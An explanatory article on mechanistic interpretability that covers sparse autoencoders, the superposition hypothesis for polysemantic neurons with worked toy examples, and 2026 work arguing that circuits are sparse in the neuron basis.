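# Why some puzzles about the insides of neural networks stay unsolved for years, and what that implies for timelines

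## How researchers look inside neural networks, and when a puzzle counts as solved

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not write the weights themselves. A company can therefore train and sell a chatbot without knowing much about how it works inside. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

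The current programme took shape when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that single neurons, and even single weights, are worth thousands of hours of study. Several puzzles from those early years are still open. To follow them, readers need to know a few terms, a few experimental tests and one tool.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron, in this sense, is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone:

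$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

An invented neuron in an image classifier has three inputs, which measure how much wheel, window and fur the earlier parts of the network have found in a patch of a photograph. Its weights are 1.0, 0.8 and −1.5, and its bias is −0.5. A parked car might produce the inputs 2, 1 and 0, and the neuron then outputs 2.0 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.3. A dog leaning out of a car might produce 1, 1 and 2. The total is then −1.7, so the neuron outputs 0. This neuron looks like a car detector, and it is easy to read because its inputs are labeled, unlike those in a real network.

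Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs feed into the next. A neuron's activation is its value for a given input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field its standard way of thinking about that vector, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their output back into it. With normalisation steps left out, the stream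 after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention part has added its share. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything that every part has written along the way, and a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

Inside the MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are at least a sensible place to look for meaning. Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way.

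### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or the fact that a text is in Arabic. Olah and colleagues conjectured that features correspond to directions in activation space, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1), and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A feature represented by a single neuron has the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1).

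Researchers treat features as directions, but this is a working assumption. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it, and they cite cases where a straight line does not fit. The field's main tool exists to find features, yet Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is still no satisfying formal definition of one.

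A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found families of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. When they looked at the weights connecting early, cruder curve detectors to the later ones, the algorithm was more or less visible. The positive weights between detectors of similar orientation lie along the shape of a curve, and the weights between detectors of opposing orientation are inhibitory.

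### Testing a claim about an internal part

Researchers can experiment on neural networks more freely than neuroscientists can on brains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that they can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. The difficulty is drawing the right conclusions from the results.

Researchers usually start with the inputs that activate a part of the network most strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined such inputs with unusual care for a candidate Arabic-script feature in a small one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% where the activation was strong and only 25% where it was barely above zero. The feature also missed some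 Arabic, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. The label therefore fits the feature's strong activations well but is doubtful for weak ones.

Less careful labelling can go badly wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features this way, arguing that most of this feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Sharkey and colleagues add that human annotators have given the same direction quite different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples, and that people can find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Top examples are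 correlational evidence, so they suggest a hypothesis but don't test it.

Researchers test an interpretation by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they set a part's activation to zero (or to its average), run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the outputs. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. In steering, researchers instead increase a part's activation. The same team prompted the model with the numbers from one to ten, held the feature at its highest observed value, and sampled continuations, which were consistent with the feature representing Arabic. Anthropic demonstrated steering publicly with *Golden Gate Claude*, a chatbot whose replies began to centre on the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was turned up.

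Patching is a subtler intervention that replaces an activation with one from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If a researcher patches in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched parts carry whatever distinguishes the two countries. The experiment can't detect anything the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

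None of these interventions is decisive alone. An ablation may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage may be due to that unfamiliar state. If an ablation does no damage, a backup pathway may have taken over. Barez and colleagues therefore separate necessity (the behaviour suffers without the circuit) from sufficiency (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, which is impressive for such a young science but leaves 20–40% unexplained.

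The more demanding standard is that a researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights. Olah and colleagues went further with the curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

### The sparse autoencoder

For all these tests, researchers must first choose a part of the network to test. Single neurons are an obvious choice, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

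It works in two steps. An encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each dictionary entry, with ReLU setting the negative ones to zero. These non-negative numbers are the latents, $z_i$. A decoder then multiplies each dictionary entry $d_i$, a direction of length one, by its latent, and adds everything up to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

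Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the biases to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero. (Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the *k* largest latents.)

A toy case shows the machinery. Let the activations have two dimensions, and let the dictionary have three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Use the same three vectors as encoder weights, with all biases zero. For the activation (−2.6, −4.3) the encoder computes −2.6, −4.3 and 5.0, and ReLU leaves the latents 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns five times the third entry, which is (−3, −4). The reconstruction misses by (0.4, −0.3), a squared error of 0.25. Here is the same calculation for three activations:

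| Activation | Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, −0.2) | 3.0, 0, 0 | (3.0, 0) | 0.04 |
| (−0.4, 4.5) | 0, 4.5, 0 | (0, 4.5) | 0.16 |
| (−2.6, −4.3) | 0, 0, 5.0 | (−3.0, −4.0) | 0.25 |

Three entries can serve a two-dimensional space because only one of them is active at a time.

But the third activation can also be described exactly, as 5.375 of the third entry plus 0.625 of the first. The exact description has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.60 against 0.75), but the one-latent description has the lower loss when λ = 0.5 (2.75 against 3.00). The researcher chooses λ, and so influences what the dictionary ends up containing. This is why it helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, which may or may not match anything the original network represents.

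The usual score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average every time. In the toy case, the average is (0, 0). The squared errors add up to 0.45 and the squared distances from the average add up to 54.70, so the FVU is about 0.8%. Deleting the third dictionary entry raises it to 47%.

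Real dictionaries are much bigger. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call the unexplained remainder "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

A low FVU can make an SAE look better than it is, however. In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, so an SAE that reproduces that direction gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs the others poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

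### From noticed to resolved

To say how long a puzzle has lasted, one needs to say what counts as its beginning and its end. Six stages give enough detail to put dates on:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Noticed | Somebody has published the odd observation |
| Named | Researchers share a term for it |
| Given a hypothesis | Somebody has proposed a cause definite enough to be wrong |
| Given a tool | Researchers have a method for working on it in real networks |
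| Tested by others | People outside the original group have tried to break the explanation |
| Resolved | The explanation predicts new cases, has survived those attempts, and no longer faces serious dispute |

The order can vary. Sparse dictionaries, for example, came from research on natural images in the 1990s, long before anyone applied them to a language model.

The last row has three requirements because each is weak without the others. Predicting new cases rules out explanations fitted to the data afterwards. Outside testing matters because proponents pick their own examples; Bricken and colleagues say they chose the Arabic feature and the others presented with it because they were easy to analyse. An absence of dispute alone might only mean that people have lost interest. It is especially weak evidence in a field that, as Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020, had no consensus on what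 to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. Barez and colleagues were still calling for standardised evaluation in 2026. Scope also matters, because an explanation that is beyond dispute for a tiny network can be a guess for a large one.

A puzzle can stay unsolved after a useful tool arrives, so the tool's arrival doesn't show when the puzzle was solved. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can turn unreadable activations into fairly readable latents, which is useful whether or not anyone knows why the activations were unreadable. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions. SAEs owe much of their popularity to this hypothesis, but their success doesn't prove it, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, as Barez and colleagues note. Sharkey and colleagues think it unclear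 whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice, and they complain that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. It can even be hard to tell whether an SAE is working, and Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of whether theirs was.

With dates for these stages, we can ask how quickly researchers reach this kind of understanding. The practical question is whether they can reach it soon enough for high-stakes assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify relying on an AI system where an undetected flaw could do severe harm. Companies and governments will decide on their own schedule whether to rely on AI in such cases, even if the puzzles are still unsolved.

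## Why one neuron responds to cats and cars: polysemantic neurons and the superposition explanation

InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had seen milder cases before. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a channel (one neuron applied at every position in the image) that responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine images that activated it most strongly contained flowers, so anyone who looked only at those would have called it a face detector.

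### From an odd neuron to a hypothesis

The cat-and-car neuron, unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, appeared in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the neuron fire more. A single picture made this way can miss much of what a neuron responds to, so they produced several at once and also optimized them to differ from each other. For unit 55, the pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

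In 2017, researchers concluded only that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. Random combinations of neurons often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons did. Nobody knew how to pick out the good combinations or what else to use instead of neurons.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues returned to the same neuron and argued that it was responding to several distinct things rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the pictures showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. They also explained why such neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider them one at a time. Researchers took another look at these neurons in 2026.

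Their more interesting evidence was a circuit. The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over a number of neurons that mostly do something else, many of them dog detectors, rather than feeding into another, perhaps better, car detector as one might expect.

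In this case, the network had a clean car detector and then mixed its signal with dogs, so the mixing looked to Olah and colleagues "in some sense, deliberate". The cat-and-car neuron, by contrast, might only have meant that the network had never managed to separate cats from cars. Olah and colleagues named the mixing superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can work out which one a shared neuron is responding to.

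The circuit is good evidence that mixing can occur after a clean detector exists, but weaker evidence about why it occurs. Olah and colleagues said they believed mixing saves neurons, and the weights of one circuit can't show whether the layer was short of neurons.

### A network with known features

It is hard to test the idea in a real network because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by making up the features themselves. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the $n$ numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct them:

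$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction that feature $i$ gets in the small space. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ points along each of these directions. The output for feature $i$, before ReLU, is therefore

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference: if two directions overlap, one feature's presence looks like a bit of the other. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how much each feature matters:

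$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In a real network, a feature that hardly affects the final answer would have low importance.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Drop the ReLU and the bias, and suppose that the features are independent with mean zero and variance one. The average loss is then

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} I_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

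Storing another feature reduces the error from missing features, but overlapping directions increase the error from interference. Once the dimensions run out, an additional feature adds at least as much error as it removes, so a linear model does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and dropping the rest. With a ReLU, the model can do better by storing more than $m$ features, as long as the features are sparse.

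### Five features in two dimensions

Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so five features have to overlap. If they are spread out evenly, they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with the other two.

To keep the arithmetic easy, every direction has length 1, every active feature has strength 1, and the bias is zero. The last column below is for an alternative model that gives features 1 and 2 one dimension each and outputs zero for the other three.

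| Active features | Pentagon's reconstruction | Pentagon's squared error | Rival's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.31, 1, 0.31, 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 | 1 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 3 |

When only feature 1 is active, the pentagon reconstructs it correctly but also outputs a small false value for each neighbouring feature. ReLU removes two larger errors of −0.81. Without it, the squared error would be 1.50 instead of 0.19. The rival's squared error averages 0.60 over the five features, so the pentagon does better only because of the ReLU.

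Some combinations of active features produce badly wrong outputs. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive. When all five are active, their directions cancel out and the hidden layer's values are all zero.

Sparsity makes these failures tolerable. In the experiment that produced the regular pentagon, each feature was present in one input out of twenty. At that rate, 77% of inputs have no active features, about 20% have exactly one, and just over 2% have two or more. Averaged over all inputs, the squared error in this simplified version is about 0.06 for the pentagon and 0.15 for the rival.

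A negative bias can also remove the neighbours' false outputs. Setting every bias to −0.31 reduces them to zero, but it also reduces the true feature's output from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to 1.20 and setting the bias to about −0.45 makes a lone feature at full strength come back exactly. But a lone feature at half strength comes back as only 0.28, and one weaker than 0.31 disappears. Elhage and colleagues found a similar compromise in their trained models, which had a slightly negative bias and directions slightly longer than one.

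### What happened in training

The pentagon also appeared in training. When the features were dense and varied in importance, the trained network represented the two most important in a dimension each and left out the other three. When five equally important features were sparse, it arranged them in a pentagon. Making one of them more common pushed the other four away from it. When one became rare enough, the pentagon suddenly collapsed. The other four features formed two pairs of opposites, and the network no longer represented the rare one.

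The smallest experiment had two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the trained network ignored the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied.

With 400 features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

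$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature's share of a dimension shrinks as other features' directions overlap more with its own. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1/2.5, or two fifths, of a dimension. The measured values clustered at such fractions, including a half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this tidy geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

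Mathematicians have since made the central idea more precise. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it by storing three colours in a plane, with red, green and blue 120° apart. A dark red and a medium salmon then land on the same point, so no decoder can distinguish them. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present, every point can be decoded in only one way.

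Superposition can provably work in a version of the toy model where each feature is either on or off. If the features' directions are suitably arranged, the model's formula correctly identifies which features are on, whatever the combination, provided that the number on at once is at most on the order of the square root of the number of neurons. The theorems do not show whether training a language model produces such an arrangement.

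### Bad marks for neurons, better marks for latents

By 2023 it was clear that neurons like the cat-and-car neuron were common, at least in language models. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An annotator scored neurons and SAE latents, without knowing which were which, out of 14 for how confident, consistent and specific an explanation of each was. The median neuron scored 0 because the annotator could not form a hypothesis about what it represented.

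That exercise had one annotator, who was also an author of the paper, and covered 162 neurons and latents. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. A model then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would fire, and they compared the predictions with the neuron's actual activity. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%. Around 1,000 scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

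The 1.7% figure depends on how well GPT-4 writes explanations as well as on the neurons themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans, so a patient person might have been able to explain some of the neurons that GPT-4 couldn't. But Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the scoring was also generous in one respect. It used a mixture of a neuron's strongest examples and random text. For a neuron that rarely fires, this mainly tests whether the explanation can distinguish strong activity from none. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested some of the explanations more strictly, by checking whether each neuron fired on all the text that its explanation described and on no other text. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

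If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, it should be possible to find more interpretable units by looking at directions other than single neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the one-layer model, and concentrated on one with 4,096. In the blind scoring, they rated a latent's strong, medium and weak activations separately, since many neurons seem to respond to one thing until one checks their weaker activations. The median score for these ranges was 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, a language model used an explanation of a unit to pick out the tokens that the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

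Besides the latent for Arabic script, the SAE found latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of encoding data as text. These were almost undetectable in single neurons. Even for the neuron whose activity best matched the DNA latent, DNA made up only a tiny fraction of what it fired on. The latents didn't just reflect patterns in the text. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new SAE on it, they got many latents for single words and could make little sense of the rest. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE had very similar latents for all four kinds of text.

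Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues urged considerable caution about that number, partly because they expected that recovering the rest would take more and more latents. Still, Olah soon said that the problem had become an engineering one. The next question was whether the method would work on a model that people used.

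Templeton and colleagues tried dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million that did. Some latents were still impressive. One in the smallest dictionary fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other programming errors.

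Steering showed that this latent affected Claude's behaviour. When the team turned it far up on correct code, Claude produced an error message for an error that didn't exist. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Other latents each responded to a single concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text.

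The latents again did better than the neurons, but this comparison relied less on human judgement. The team inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. In the larger comparisons, the model Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations, predicted activations from them and rated how specific each unit was. Most latents also had no close counterpart among the neurons. For 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3.

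These results made superposition the standard explanation. Templeton and colleagues called it a hypothesis and built on it, which was reasonable. Some researchers and grantmakers went further and used "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms.

Polysemanticity is the observation that one neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Superposition is one explanation for it, and it requires features to be directions in the network's activation space and to outnumber that space's dimensions. The size of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary can't show that features outnumber dimensions, because researchers choose how many latents to include. The network could have far fewer features than the SAE has latents, since larger dictionaries tend to split one latent into several.

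### Mixed neurons without superposition

Neurons can look polysemantic even in a network with enough room for all its features. For example, two neurons might store two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rather than along the neurons' own axes. Both neurons then look polysemantic, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles, and rotating the axes by 45° recovers both features perfectly.

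This could happen in practice. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favours features that line up with neurons. But when features are sparse, lining up helps mostly on the rare inputs where two of them occur together, and random noise or a penalty on the weights can outweigh that benefit. Chance can also put several features on the same neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes pushed several features towards one neuron, and training left them there.

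Bricken and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to train models without superposition. They allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different token, and that the model has a single neuron which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This polysemantic neuron's activation is the same for A and B, so no decoder could use it to tell them apart.

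Non-linear representations might also explain some polysemantic neurons. If a feature is a direction, doubling the activation should give more of the same feature. Researchers at Conjecture scaled the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 and found that their meaning changed in later layers. Shi and colleagues also cite trained language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. A neuron that crosses such a curve in two places might respond to two very different values of the same quantity, and someone who expected a single direction would call it polysemantic.

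One alternative is a compositional code, which has no features in the usual sense. For example, a network could number eight unrelated facts from 0 to 7 and store each number in binary, using three neurons. The neuron for the last digit would fire for facts 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have nothing in common except their odd numbers. Known constructions of this kind often need weights so extreme that training is unlikely to find them, but a network that has to memorise a lot of patternless data might still use something similar.

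Alternatively, the neuron may represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a neuron that tracks entropy respond to heat and to gases mixing, and conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations predict different things, so experiments could separate them, at least in principle.

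Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions: the directions of the features overlap, and a single decoder can recover all of the features to a stated accuracy. The most direct evidence for it would be recovering more features than the layer has dimensions. Rotated axes could not explain that result, because a space has only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions. If a rotation gave a complete set of clean features instead, superposition would not be needed. Labeling individual neurons cannot settle the question, however many are labeled, because the labels don't show how many features there are or the angles between them.

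Widening the layer is one way to test why features share neurons. If they share because the layer has too few neurons, widening it should reduce the sharing, whereas features that landed on the same neuron by chance might stay there. The result would be hard to interpret in a large language model, because the features might still outnumber the dimensions after a big increase in width.

Scaling the activations, as in the Conjecture experiment, is a reasonable test for non-linear representations. Failure to recover a feature with a linear readout doesn't show that its representation is non-linear, because superposition can also make a linear readout fail. For example, two on-or-off features can be stored in opposite directions in one dimension, so that the hidden value is the first minus the second. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout then explains only half of each feature's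 variance, however sparse the features are. A ReLU readout makes errors only when both features are present, so if each is present 5% of the time, it explains about 95% of the variance.

To understand a compositional code, one would look at what its parts do in combination. Flipping the last digit in the example changes fact 6 into fact 7 and fact 2 into fact 3, and no description of the digit's "meaning" predicts either change. An SAE trained on such a code would have trouble finding a small set of parts that mean the same thing each time they appear, so it would probably need a separate latent for each fact.

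### What nobody had measured

Before 2022, superposition was a plausible explanation for one car circuit. The toy models then showed, with the true features known, that ordinary training produces superposition under some conditions, and that both sparsity and a non-linear step matter. They could not show how much of the polysemanticity in a real network comes from superposition. In September 2026, six years after *Zoom In*, Shi and colleagues listed rotated axes and training noise as competing explanations, and said that researchers had not measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

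Ivanitskiy and colleagues sound more confident, and write of ample evidence for superposition "in the wild". One of their examples is the vector that a language model assigns to the word "tie", which is roughly a sum of vectors related to clothing and to sporting results. This shows mixing in a model trained on real text, but nobody expected the individual coordinates of word vectors to be meaningful, so it doesn't show why a neuron would respond to both cats and cars.

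One attempt to connect the toy model to large networks looks at how their errors shrink as they get wider. Shi and colleagues describe a version of the toy model, due to Liu and colleagues (2025), in which strong superposition makes the loss inversely proportional to the width. Published language models came close, with an exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. But Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final step, where the model turns its last vector into a prediction. They did not measure the intermediate layers, where the polysemantic neurons are.

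## Whether single neurons were readable all along

Even without such measurements, most researchers worked as though single neurons were the wrong unit and anyone tracing a circuit in a language model first had to train an SAE or something like it. In 2026 several groups tested this assumption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents, and identified a reason others had missed this.

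### A fair trial for neurons

Neurons in current language models are a bit more elaborate than the ReLU kind. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate $g$ and a second value $u$, and combines them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so SiLU behaves like a smoothed ReLU. If g = 2, then SiLU(g) is about 1.76, and the neuron's activation $a$ is 5.3 when u = 3 and −5.3 when u = −3. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can push the model in either of two opposite directions. Researchers often label these "poles" separately.

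The vectors that a layer's neurons write are added together, and the sum has only the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Earlier circuit researchers used these coordinates as the "neurons" in their comparisons with SAEs. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations $a$ instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

Their main test was a grammar exercise for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and should then consider "does" more likely than "do". Its preference, $m$, is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. To test a circuit, the researchers fix every unit outside it at its average activation and see how much of the preference survives:

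$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

The term $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when every unit is fixed at its average. If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.65 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 3.15/3.5 = 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction, measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model running. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task too.

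The model has too many neurons to test in every combination, so the researchers need a score for ranking them. One option is to multiply a neuron's activation by the slope of $m$, meaning how fast the preference changes as the activation changes, but curved functions distort this score. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but its slope at 2 is 1.09, so the input gets credit for 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the entire output. The paper's method, RelP, freezes the σ(g) factor in SiLU at its value for the current input, which is 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives the correct 1.76. It also freezes attention weights and normalisation factors. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the credit for each, because each would otherwise get credit for the whole product. The researchers use the frozen network only to rank the neurons, and they test the resulting circuit on the original network.

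With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while the older method needed ten. Neurons also did well when the researchers removed the matched sentence pairs (one singular, one plural) that had helped pick out the relevant units.

They then tried a question that takes two steps: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? Tracing the answer gave 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital, and the groups matched those that earlier researchers had found in a different model with a learned dictionary. Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states. On a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the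 capital to the state in most cases. (Steering the group for "state" never changed the top answer.)

This is good evidence that neurons deserve a place in circuit research, but the circuits are still hard to read. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit also had high scores, and the grammar task required around 100,000 connections between neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They showed that neurons are no worse than SAE latents for circuit research, which leaves open whether a typical neuron means anything in particular.

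### The cat-and-car neuron, reconsidered

The best-known attack on the old view came from Nick Cammarata, who had helped create it. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and later started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, took back much of that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the canonical examples of superposition were misreadings and that most neurons make sense when examined with good tools. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and some of its claims are much better supported than others.

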